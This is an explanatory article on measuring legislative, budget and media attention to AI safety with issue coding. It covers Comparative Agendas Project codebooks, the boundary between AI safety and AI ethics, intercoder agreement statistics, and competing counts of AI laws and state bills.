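# Measuring AI safety attention in legislatures, budgets and media through issue coding

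## What issue coding measures and what counts as AI safety

Issue coding measures which subjects a legislature, government or news outlet deals with, and how much. A researcher collects records such as bills, speeches, budget lines or news stories, assigns each one to a category in a written list called a codebook, and counts the records in each category. Applied to artificial intelligence, the method can show what share of a parliament's debates concerns AI systems escaping human control, or whether newspapers write more about biased algorithms than about dangerous ones. The results depend a good deal on how the codebook defines "AI safety", and researchers who have tried to define it disagree widely.

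### Why researchers count attention

The interest in counting attention to issues comes from agenda-setting research, which studies how some issues come to seem important while others go unnoticed. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw started this research with a study of the 1968 US presidential election in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, they compared what one hundred residents thought was the most important election issue with what the local news media treated as most important, and found a strong correlation. Political scientists later asked the same question about governments. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) announces a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők that follows more than fifty years of this work, up to automated text classification.

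Governments can't take on every problem at once, so political scientists study which ones they take up. For their 1993 book on American politics, Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used titles and abstracts to record the date and a few basic facts for over 22,000 media stories and over 6,500 congressional hearings, on nuclear power, pesticides and other topics. *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) explains that this was enough because measuring how much attention an issue gets, and whether the tone is friendly or critical, doesn't require reading every document closely. Baumgartner and Jones then asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a database of all congressional hearings since 1947. The foundation turned them down, saying it was impossible, but the database was eventually built and grew into the Comparative Agendas Project (CAP), a network that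 by 2019 was coding policy activity in over a dozen countries with one shared topic list.

Bevan's *Gone Fishing* defines policy attention as the substantive focus of the policy that an observation uses, proposes or discusses, whether the observation supports or opposes that policy. A speech demanding strict controls on advanced AI models therefore adds as much to the count as a speech ridiculing them. CAP deliberately leaves out left-right positions. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a minimum-wage bill that looks left-wing until one learns that it replaces a higher minimum. An AI bill could easily work the same way if it imposed mild safety duties but included a clause cancelling stricter local rules. A topic code would correctly record the bill as attention to safety, but a reader who took the count as a measure of how protective the law is would be misled.

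### How a coding exercise runs

Issue coding starts with choosing which records to include. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) coded research papers instead of laws, but the study documents its steps unusually well and directly addresses the line between safety and ethics. Silva collected 69,344 papers from ten AI conferences and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. Researchers studying a legislature would similarly have to decide whether to include bills that never left committee, or written questions as well as speeches.

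The count also depends on the unit, which is the thing that receives a code. For example, a budget bill might have 400 sections, one of which sets up a laboratory for testing AI models. If the unit is the bill, the coder files it under public finance and AI safety is counted zero times. If the unit is the section, AI safety is counted once in 400. Both counts are valid, but they can't go on the same chart because they use different units.

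Then the researcher writes the codebook, which needs definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. Its categories can be new or borrowed from an existing scheme, such as the CAP topic list or the taxonomy of AI risks compiled at MIT. A CAP rule that Bevan calls "policy not targets" matters a lot for AI. Terrorism, for example, is a target, and the policies aimed at it may belong to policing, banking or air travel. AI is very often a target, or a tool, in the same way.

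The codebook must also specify how many codes an item can receive. In single-label coding, each item gets exactly one category. The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* uses this method and advises analysts to check related and general subtopics too, since items that touch several subjects can be coded there. Shares add up to 100%, so one issue's share can rise only if another's falls, but secondary themes go unrecorded. Multi-label coding gives an item every category that applies, which records secondary themes but can count one broad bill many times. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 609 (9.5%) of 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics contained keywords from both lists. A single-label scheme would have to assign each of those papers to either safety or ethics. Comprehensive AI bills probably mix topics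 more than research papers do.

The researcher then trains coders, has at least two of them code the same sample separately, and measures how much they agree. CAP's founders found that students learned the job quickly. Many projects now use language models. Silva used a cheap model to screen all the papers, then a longer prompt to examine the ones that passed.

Researchers count items only after coding them, and they need a denominator, such as all accepted papers, to turn the count into a share. Silva's count of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. But the conferences almost tripled in size over the same years, so safety papers' share of accepted papers rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Legislative counts have the same problem whenever the number of bills or sitting days changes.

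### Three working definitions and the cases that strain them

As a working definition, AI safety means preventing harm, including loss of control, from AI systems that fail, act against human intentions or have dangerous capabilities. AI ethics covers fairness, discrimination, privacy, transparency and rights in the use of AI. General technology policy covers promoting, funding, adopting or regulating technology without a focus on AI safety or ethics, such as a tax credit for data centres or a national strategy for getting small businesses to adopt AI.

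This definition of safety falls between narrower and broader ones. Silva's is narrower, limited to highly capable systems and to misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risk, because the leading AI developers' safety frameworks cover these. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a broader one that groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The meaning of "safety" has also changed over time. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape from the mid-2010s; safety research began with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expanded to include technical governance and system safety after critics complained that it sidelined social effects. A codebook that counts whatever speakers call "safety" would therefore measure use of the word rather than attention to a fixed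 set of issues.

**Robustness** is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. It produces the largest measured disagreement. Silva took 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified and reclassified them under the tighter definition. Silva kept 81.1% of the 2,091 ethics papers in that category, but only 27.3% of the 1,882 safety papers. Another 31.0% of the safety papers went to a separate class for reliability and explanation, and 32.1% went to general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, while Silva counts robustness as safety only for language models and AI agents. Under the working definition, a law on testing self-driving cars or diagnostic software is about safety because the harm comes from a system failing, while a grant to make crop forecasts more accurate is technology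 policy.

Whether explainability counts as AI ethics or AI safety depends on its purpose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that both fields work on it. Ethics papers study explanations of automated decisions that are missing, unsuitable or useless to the person affected, while safety papers study the inside of models to understand, monitor and control them. So a right to know why a bank's software refused a loan belongs under ethics, and a duty on developers to let inspectors search a model for hidden dangerous behaviour belongs under safety. Many texts use the word "transparent" without giving a purpose. The 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled explainability were spread across all four of Silva's classes, with fewer than half in any one class.

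A system that makes deepfakes usually does exactly what its user wants, so "failure" describes the problem poorly. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, puts deepfake misinformation under ethics, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat malicious use as a concern that the two fields increasingly share. The working definitions suggest coding fake intimate images as ethics, because consent and privacy are at stake, but the case for coding election fakes that way is less clear. A sensible codebook gives deepfakes their own subcode, so that an analyst can move them all between ethics and safety and check whether the trend holds. It may not hold in a legislature that is considering many deepfake bills.

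Children's online safety mostly falls outside AI safety, despite the shared word. A bill on age checks for social media is general technology policy. The closest codes in the Comparative Agendas Project's scheme are 1207, which includes child pornography and sexual exploitation, and 1525, consumer fraud and safety, and neither is specific to AI. A bill about chatbots that encourage self-harm does count as AI safety, even if its sponsor is unfamiliar with alignment, because it concerns an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

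*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety cover harm in non-adversarial settings and security cover deliberate attacks. This would exclude models that can break into computer networks, which the developers' frameworks treat as a central danger. The working definition therefore includes that ability in AI safety as a dangerous capability, but codes a programme that buys AI tools to defend government networks as technology policy. A keyword series for "AI safety" could also fall while discussion of the subject continued under another name. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, reports that political attacks on the term led to some rebranding as "AI security".

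### Whether to split safety from ethics at all

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On this view, bias and privacy violations are safety problems too. They reject the rival Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the term for disasters caused by future systems. They argue that it explains harms poorly, because a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely the text it learned from. They also argue that it works badly in practice, because it gives some ways of reducing harm lower priority before anyone has compared their merits. They think AI companies should stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their definition still excludes some ethical questions, namely those about legitimate power,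 justice for people already harmed, and transparency as a value in itself.

Roytburg and Miller also want integration. They found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network of authors stayed within one camp.

*Safe AI and moral AI*, by contrast, argues that safety and morality are logically independent. An abusive chatbot locked in a laboratory with a few unbothered researchers is safe but immoral, while a machine that follows a moral theory flawlessly could be unsafe, for example by sacrificing human test subjects to maximise expected utility. *Alignment and safety part one* argues that people worried about human extinction broadened "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, and that the term then became too broad to identify that concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on shared problems but warn that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of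 inquiry. By their classification, 95.4% of 3,536 papers don't engage substantially with the other field.

Most of this dispute is about how to organise research and whom governments should consult, so one can agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini on all of it and still code the two subjects separately. Separate counts keep detail that a merged count loses, and they can still be added together. In Silva's figures, safety and ethics together rose from about 5% of papers in 2020 to about 12% in 2025, but the total doesn't show that safety supplied most of the rise and overtook ethics. Separate counts are also the only way to test the most heated claim in the dispute, that talk of catastrophe crowds out talk of present harms. Häggström points out that the effect could run either way, since interest in one field may draw more attention to both, and cites preliminary studies that lean towards ethics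 having gained.

Separating safety from ethics risks circularity. Silva, a critic of the narrow definition, reports that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, but acknowledges that this partly follows from the coding rules, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. To address this, Silva coded the vocabulary of each abstract independently of its class and found that only 3 of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in safety terms. Anyone coding legislation could use the same method.

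### Measuring agreement and accuracy

A definition is of little use if two people apply it differently. The plainest check is percent agreement, the share of items to which both coders gave the same label. Its weakness shows up with rare subjects, and AI safety is a rare subject in nearly any parliament. Suppose two coders go through 1,000 speeches and flag those about AI safety:

| | Coder B flags | Coder B does not flag | Total |
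|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 speeches, or 98%. Yet of the 30 speeches that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is observed agreement and Pe is chance agreement, calculated from how often each coder uses each label. Here, by chance, both coders would flag a speech 0.02 × 0.02 of the time and both leave it unflagged 0.98 × 0.98 of the time, so Pe is 0.9608 and kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with several coders and missing labels. Here it is also about 0.49.

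Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement (Pe) differently. With two categories, Pe is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items the coders flag. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term can't exceed 0.5. If π is 0.02 and observed agreement is 0.98, Pe is 0.0392 and AC1 is 0.9408 / 0.9608, or about 0.98.

So the same 1,000 decisions score either 0.49 or 0.98. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out the usual scale for kappa, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who invented the scale, admitted that its cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using it to interpret AC1 at all.

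The same gap appears in real projects. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders labelled 1,482 social media posts with ten codes, several of them very rare. Average agreement was 94.9% and AC1 was 0.93, while kappa and alpha were both around 0.51. The study uses AC1 as its main measure and treats the low kappas as deflated. But *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports both Gwet's criticism of kappa and a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is very hard to reach when nearly all the subjects are alike. On that view, a low kappa reflects a problem with the data rather than with the formula. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) compares 23 indices, finds kappa and alpha poor guides to true reliability in a controlled experiment, and reports no consensus on which index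 is best.

A high AC1 can be misleading on its own when an issue is rare. If coder A is replaced with someone who never flags anything, agreement with coder B is still 98% and AC1 is still about 0.98. Kappa drops to zero, which seems fairer because the new coder has found no AI safety speeches.

Precision, recall and F1 avoid the difficulty by ignoring the many items that both coders mark as irrelevant. They treat a reference, usually an expert's labels, as the truth. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, recall is the share of relevant items that the coder flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If coder B is the expert, coder A has a precision of 10 in 20, a recall of 10 in 20, and an F1 of 0.5. Both coders still report the same total, 20 speeches or 2%, because coder A's 10 wrong flags offset the 10 speeches it missed. When one kind of error is more common than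 the other, the total is biased and an analyst has to correct it statistically.

Researchers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Silva instructed the screening model to keep uncertain cases, which favours recall, and used a second stage to restore precision. That stage confirmed 2,182 of 3,172 candidate safety papers. One author reviewed 30 screening decisions on which the study's model and a second model differed. The study's model was wrong in 18 of them, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped.

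The checking procedure can also raise agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their own scores with a language model's on how papers engage with and integrate the other field, and kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These changes may well have improved the scores, but only the first two kappas measure agreement between independent judgments.

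## How general policy codebooks file items about AI

CAP, the obvious dataset to search for AI safety bills, has no category for AI in its topic list, which makes these bills harder to count. Coders put each AI bill under the older subject that fits it best, using rules that political scientists wrote with other problems in mind.

### The CAP topic list

*CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) sets out 21 major topics, such as health, defence and technology, and 220 subtopics. Each subtopic belongs to one major topic, which is shown by the first digits of its code. For example, 1803 is exports, within topic 18, foreign trade. Codes ending in 00 are for general items, and those ending in 99 are for items that fit no other subtopic.

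The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has fuller rules. Its "policy not targets" rule extends to policy instruments, so a change to the tax deduction for mortgages goes under consumer mortgages, not tax. A hearing on both water and air pollution goes under 700, general environment. In the rare cases when an item spans two major topics equally, the coder picks the lower number. The project team admits that this last rule is arbitrary.

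Topic 17, technology, has ten subtopics, four of which cover space, broadcasting and weather forecasting. An AI bill could fall under any of the other six.

| Code | Scope in the master list | Examples in the US codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 General | Space, science, technology and communications in general | US technology policy; automation and technological change |
| 1705 Science transfer | Technology transfer and international scientific cooperation | Transfer of technology from government to private industry |
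| 1706 Telecommunications | Telephones, mobile phones, high-speed internet infrastructure | Cell phones; smartphone addiction |
| 1709 Computers | The computer industry, internet regulation, cyber security | High-performance computers; hacking; social media; cryptocurrency |
| 1798 Research and development | Research that no other subtopic covers | Robotics research; National Science Foundation budgets |
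| 1799 Other | Whatever is left | US time zones; sightings of UFOs |

The Comparative Agendas Project (CAP) asks users to cite a 2025 codebook, but the master list that carries this citation is version 1.1, from August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. That version reworded three of the technology subtopics. The main change to subtopic 1709 was that "computer security" became "cyber security".

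### Six imaginary bills

The six invented bills below show how these rules apply to AI. Each is listed with the codes that a careful coder would probably consider.

| Bill | Likely code | Rival code |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must check hiring software for racial bias | 201, minority discrimination | 505, fair labour standards |
| Government agencies may not use AI to search citizens' private records | 208, right to privacy | 1709, if the bill restricts companies instead |
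| AI developers must pay for copyrighted training data | 1522, copyrights and patents | None obvious |
| The army buys drones that choose their own targets | 1610, military procurement | 1698, if the money pays for research |
| Chip makers need a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad | 1803, exports | None obvious |
| Developers must test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release | 1709, computers | 1799, other technology, or 1525, consumer safety |

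Small differences in wording can change the hiring bill's code. If it covered age and sex as well as race, the American coders would use 200, general civil rights, because their codebook puts employment discrimination against several groups there. A coder who saw it mainly as labour law would choose 505. If civil rights and labour law seemed equally important, the coder would use the lower number, which would return the bill to 201.

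The two codebooks differ on the privacy bill. The American version of 208 covers privacy from government, and a cross-reference assigns 1709 to disputes over internet data that private firms collect. The master list has no such split and puts privacy rights under 208. So a bill to stop companies from training models on people's personal posts would be a computer bill in the American codes, but a coder with only the master list could easily file it under civil rights.

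The testing bill is the hardest to place. It regulates part of the computer industry, which points to 1709. A coder who sees a model as an unsafe product would prefer 1525, as would one who finds the two codes equally suitable, because ties go to the lower number. A coder could also choose 1799, because the American codebook keeps its "other" codes for issues with too few cases to justify a category. If the tests were about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a coder might follow the American guideline on bioterrorism, which puts public health protection under 331, disease prevention.

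Items on AI ethics are spread across civil rights, labour and technology. Most AI safety bills would probably fall under code 1709, which also covers social media, network neutrality and cryptocurrency. Suppose a legislature considers 60 bills under 1709 in one year, including 3 on testing AI models and 20 on cryptocurrency. The next year it considers 9 on testing and 10 on cryptocurrency, and everything else stays the same. AI safety bills have tripled, but the total for 1709 has fallen from 60 to 56, so someone who sees only the total could not detect the increase.

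Single-label coding also hides AI provisions inside large laws. Under the Policy Agendas Project's *Congressional Quarterly Almanac Data Codebook* (2015), an article on an omnibus bill gets the code of the main issue, so an article on a defence act with a long section on AI testing would be coded as defence. For laws that passed, the American team partly addresses this with a separate dataset that codes each title, or major division, of a long law. AI provisions with their own title would get their own row, but there would still be no AI code for it.

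The published American bill series also can't show attention to AI safety for the simpler reason that it stops in 2016. The Comparative Agendas Project's download page lists 463,929 congressional bills in the series.

### How closely coders must agree

The American team trains new coders on older data until they match earlier coders on about 95% of major topics and 75% of subtopics. For most datasets, two people then code each item independently and discuss any disagreements. A third person decides the cases they can't settle. Across the national projects, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, agreement between coders ranges from 75% to 90% before the teams clean the data.

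These agreement percentages are not corrected for chance, though two people choosing among 220 subtopics will seldom agree by luck. A high average can still hide disagreement about a subject as rare as AI safety. The training method is also weaker for new subjects, because coders learn by matching past decisions and there are few about AI.

The Maxwell School's *Training Module 1* (2025), an introduction for new users and coders, puts reliability ahead of absolute validity, on the grounds that consistent codes keep the data usable over time. This is a sensible priority for a project comparing the 1950s with the 2010s. However, a team could file every AI testing bill under 1709 without disagreement and report excellent reliability, but its counts would not measure attention to AI safety in particular.

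It's also hard to know how well the standards work in practice. Benoit et al. (2025) point out that CAP's data are too expensive to replicate and that the profession has "no sense of their reproducibility".

### How the national codebooks drifted apart

Coders in one country can agree with each other and still use the same code differently from coders in another. The original American codebook grew out of congressional hearings, so it suited what Congress discusses. Teams that adopted it in other countries changed it to fit their own politics. Some split freedom of speech and freedom of religion into two codes, and some added codes for particular religions. By July 2014, fifteen projects had more than 450 subtopics between them, up from the original 225.

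Shaun Bevan took on the job of reconciling the teams' codebooks in 2012, which he describes in Baumgartner and colleagues' book. He asked each team to write an English version of its codebook and to code the same British Acts of Parliament, which he chose because they were difficult. He graded the results, then visited each team for two days to go through the differences. His first draft had about 230 subtopics. The final version had 213, after what he calls a difficult discussion at a conference in Antwerp in 2013.

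Most teams had little money left for recoding, so Bevan relied on crosswalks, which are tables that convert each national code into a master code. If one country has separate codes for local and national police and another has a single code, the crosswalk assigns all three to the same master code without anyone having to reread the documents.

A crosswalk can merge categories but can't divide them. If the Danish team created a subtopic for AI safety next year and no other team did, the crosswalk would have to put the Danish items back into 1709, or wherever else they came from, for any comparison between countries. The new code would be useful only to people studying Denmark until other teams had done the same work.

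Bevan added categories when enough countries needed them. Fishing became a subtopic of agriculture, and immigration and culture became major topics. Culture was contentious because several countries hardly have a cultural policy. Cultural laws made up as much as 7.4% of the laws France passed in some years, while Britain passed almost none over the same period. Bevan treats gaps like this as evidence that the codes work, since countries do differ in what they legislate about. By the same reasoning, an AI safety subtopic that stayed empty in most parliaments would accurately show that those parliaments were not addressing the subject.

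### What a new subtopic would take

Under a founding CAP rule, which Bryan Jones jokingly called the "prime directive", teams may add codes for new concerns or split old codes, but they may never combine existing ones. Split codes can be added back together, so old comparisons still work. The American team has not followed the rule strictly. In 2014 it merged three subtopics on alcohol and drugs, and it also merged a set of codes for foreign regions.

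The last big revision of the American codebook, in 2019, shows how much work is involved. The team wrote a short rule for every subtopic, moved items on abortion from privacy to gender discrimination, moved unemployment insurance into employee benefits, and removed a rarely used health subtopic. Then it had to correct the old data. The Comparative Agendas Project's *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates* (2019) lists the updated datasets, including bills, hearings, laws, executive orders, Supreme Court cases, presidential speeches and party platforms. Researchers who had used the earlier codes can ask for archived copies, but those copies get no further corrections.

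The 2019 codebook states that abortion has moved out of 208, but its entry for 208 still includes reproductive rights and gives abortion rights as an example. The master list also keeps abortion under privacy. American datasets carry both national and CAP codes, partly so that users can work around differences like these.

An AI subtopic would be harder to add than any of the 2019 changes. Several of those changes applied to any item that mentioned a given subject, such as abortion or child tax credits, so a text search could find nearly all the relevant items. A search for AI would be much less reliable. It could return a farm bill that mentions AI once, in a clause about crop monitoring, and miss a 1980s hearing that used the terms "expert systems" or "automation" for the same technology. The team would also have to decide whether to move items on chip exports and hiring software to the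 new code. Moving them would break the rule that coders should follow the policy area, and would make attention to trade and civil rights appear to drop.

The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Explore Policy Trends* lists 897,315 observations for the United States alone. Most have nothing to do with computers, and a team could concentrate on a handful of subtopics, but someone would still have to read the candidate items and retrain the coders. Software that assigns CAP codes would reduce this work once it had enough correctly coded AI examples to learn from.

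### The Manifesto Project's alternative

The other long-running scheme in comparative politics, now called the Manifesto Project, codes election programmes. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002) traces it to David Robertson's work on party competition in Britain in the 1970s. An international group of scholars extended it to more countries from 1979, and a research centre in Berlin has supported it since 1989. The project has labelled more than three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos.

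The Manifesto Project's coders work on much smaller units than a bill. A trained coder splits the manifesto into quasi-sentences, each of which makes a single statement, and writes one of 56 codes beside each in the margin (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011, *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*). A promise to "fund AI research and ban dangerous models" would normally count as two quasi-sentences with two codes. CAP's American team uses similarly small units to code party platforms and State of the Union speeches.

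More fundamentally, many Manifesto categories differ from CAP's in recording which side a party takes. Support for free trade and opposition to it have separate Manifesto codes, but both would fall under foreign trade in CAP.

None of the 56 categories is for AI. The nearest is 411, technology and infrastructure, which covers statements that stress the importance of modern industry, transport, communications and science. A pledge to build a national AI supercomputer would go there, along with pledges to build roads. A pledge to stop companies from releasing dangerous models fits badly, since 411 is for parties that want more technology, so a coder would probably use the category for market regulation. A promise to remove bias from the software that decides welfare claims would most likely count as a statement about equality.

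The Manifesto codes scatter AI at least as widely as CAP's do, and they group AI safety with the regulation of every other industry. A rise in code 411 is weak evidence even of enthusiasm for AI, because statements about railways could also have caused it.

Researchers who want to study AI in manifestos have had to add their own codes. *AI governance in the spotlight* hand-coded the AI content of every party's manifesto for the 2023 Dutch election. The full *DigAiPo+* (2025) database, from the University of Valencia, contains 38,356 quasi-sentences about digital matters from the Manifesto Project's texts, each coded on eight variables. One variable is the digital topic, which separates AI from cybersecurity, online platforms and data governance. The first public release contains about 15% of the quasi-sentences, from five countries.

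### Whether AI should have its own code

The best argument for leaving the topics alone is that they have lasted longer than codes tied to a particular period. The original American codebook had a subtopic for the Soviet Union and its former republics, along with other regional codes that reflected how Congress saw the world during the Cold War. Teams elsewhere couldn't agree on where to put Turkey or Egypt, and many stopped using the regional codes. Bevan considered a more modern set but decided it would soon be just as dated, so he merged nearly all the regional codes into one. A subtopic for "frontier models" could become dated in the same way. Stable topics also let researchers compare AI with earlier issues, for example by asking whether Congress treats hiring software as it once treated other forms of job discrimination.

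However, a category broad enough to last may be too broad to answer a researcher's question. Bevan concedes that the focus on policy areas is perhaps the most common criticism of CAP, and cites *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin, 2015) as an example. He replies that subjects that, like AI, cut across many policies are easy to find by searching the raw records. That works for terrorism, the case he discusses, because most texts about terrorism use the word. It works less well for AI safety, because a bill may refer to "high-risk automated systems" or "covered models" without stating its purpose.

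There is also precedent for changing the CAP codebook. Immigration was once a subtopic of labour in the American codebook, and it became a major topic when European teams showed how much attention their governments gave it. AI safety is filed under "other" because there are too few cases, and that reason weakens as legislatures produce more. A subtopic for AI within topic 17 would be defensible now if it covered only bills that regulate or promote AI systems as such. Bills on hiring bias and chip exports would stay under civil rights and trade.

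That would still leave AI safety and AI ethics mixed together and miss most of the ethics. Extra fields would work better than an extra topic. Amber Boydstun's *NYT Front Page Policy Agendas Codebook* kept the standard topics for newspaper stories and added finer codes and yes-or-no flags for subjects such as Hurricane Katrina. Coders could do the same for legislation, with separate flags for AI, safety and ethics. The hiring bill would stay in 201 and get the flags for AI and ethics. The testing bill would stay in 1709, or 1525, and get the flags for AI and safety, so the coders' disagreement about its topic would no longer affect the count. A comprehensive AI act could have all three flags. The old series would remain intact, and two dozen national teams wouldn't have to agree to change their codebooks first.

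## Keyword counts of AI in legislative records and news

The standard topic lists have no code for AI, so most published figures on how much attention legislatures give it come from keyword counts. A researcher chooses some terms, searches a set of records for them and counts the records that match, without having to write a codebook or train coders. The counts are fairly informative about attention to AI in general but much less so about attention to AI safety.

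### What the AI Index counts

The best-known counts appear in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the AI Index (2021), the consultancy McKinsey searched the proceedings of the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In the British and Canadian figures, a mention is a remark that contains either term, however often the speaker repeats it. In the American figures, a mention is an event in the Congressional Record, such as the reading of a bill. A debate in which ten members each talked about AI could therefore count as ten mentions in the British figures but only one in the American figures.

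McKinsey didn't search for the abbreviations "AI" and "ML", so it missed anyone who used only those. But including them can produce false matches. In Canada's bilingual record, for example, a search for "AI" that ignored capitalization would match the French "j'ai" ("I have").

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) extended the search to 75 countries and territories and changed the unit, counting each legislative session once if it mentioned "artificial intelligence". The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, when Spain had the most (314), followed by Ireland (145) and Australia (123). "Session" must mean something like a single sitting, because Spain had 314 in one year.

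Counting each document at most once gives a passing remark the same weight as a three-hour debate. It also favours parliaments that sit often or publish many separate transcripts, and the Index doesn't divide by the number of sittings. China's legislature publishes no full proceedings, so the team searched only the premier's annual work report, which meant China could score at most one mention a year.

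Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) no longer has a mentions series. For the US Congress, it instead counts witnesses at hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The report sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas, none of which is safety. A witness testifying about loss of control would probably fall under "general AI governance", the largest group.

For other countries, the 2026 edition counts only enacted laws and covers only the G20. Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks technology law, now uses an AI-driven browser to search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language. Google's Gemini model then classifies each text as AI legislation or not, and a second pass records details such as the law's policy objectives. The Index team checks every inclusion by hand. The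 recorded objectives can include safety, so a count of safety laws should be possible, but the published charts give only totals for AI.

The change of method had large effects on some countries:

| Country | 2025 edition: laws passed 2016–2024 | 2026 edition: laws passed 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
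| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

A running total should not fall when another year is added. The 2025 edition left out repealed laws, which could explain a small drop, but Russia is very unlikely to have repealed fifteen AI laws in a year. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ from the previous edition's because the method changed. Joining the two editions into one series would therefore show a sharp drop in Russian lawmaking that did not happen.

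Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the new series and notes that the total may understate the amount of policymaking, because a law with several AI provisions counts only once. It also notes that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

### How many AI bills American states consider

In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the number of state AI bills became part of the argument. According to *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills".

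In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) reviewed the bills and concluded that roughly 40% were not really about AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) also cites Adler as saying that some of the bills only create task forces or allocate money. It cites Dean Ball, a Trump administration official, who thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

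*Patchwork or Consensus*, a policy memo from the Institute for Family Studies, makes a similar case with figures from MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients. MultiState found 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 became law. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports a different total, roughly 100 new laws in 38 states.

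| Source of the count | What it includes | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Federation of America, September 2025 | AI bills, broadly defined | over 1,000 | 219 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Laws with "artificial intelligence" in the final text | not given | 150 |
| MultiState, 2025 | "AI-related" bills | 1,136 | 136 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2025 | "AI-related" bills | over 1,000 | about 100 |
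| MultiState, 2025, cited by the Institute for Family Studies | Laws that directly regulate AI companies | not given | 26 |
| International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited by the Consumer Federation of America | AI governance bills, narrowly defined | 56 | 6 |

Counts of AI laws range from 6 to 219, mostly because the inclusion rules differ, though the cut-off dates differ too. Stanford HAI's 150 laws could easily be rather different from MultiState's 136, despite the similar totals, because Stanford HAI searches for a phrase and MultiState judges relevance to clients.

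Some laws in the Stanford count illustrate the critics' point. Its 2025 edition describes a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, including $25 million (2%) for AI, and a New York law that makes social media companies publish their terms of service. Each counts as one AI law, as does California's SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols.

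The dispute has continued into 2026. According to the Institute for Family Studies, White House AI adviser David Sacks has cited 1,200 AI-related bills introduced in the states this year as evidence that regulation is fragmenting. That total probably also includes some marginal cases. For example, the Free State Foundation (2026) lists a South Carolina measure on collecting data from minors that is only partly about AI.

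Comparing 2026 with 2025 is also difficult. MultiState notes that in 21 states, legislators must reintroduce bills that failed by the end of 2025. Elsewhere, bills can carry over, so the same proposal might count as new in one state but not in another.

The trackers address some of the criticism in their own notes. MultiState explains that its public AI list combines its work following bills for hundreds of clients, who care about them for different reasons. It makes sense for such a list to include a budget bill with one clause on AI, because a client may need to know about that clause. Stanford HAI notes that its search for a single phrase probably captures only part of state policy on AI.

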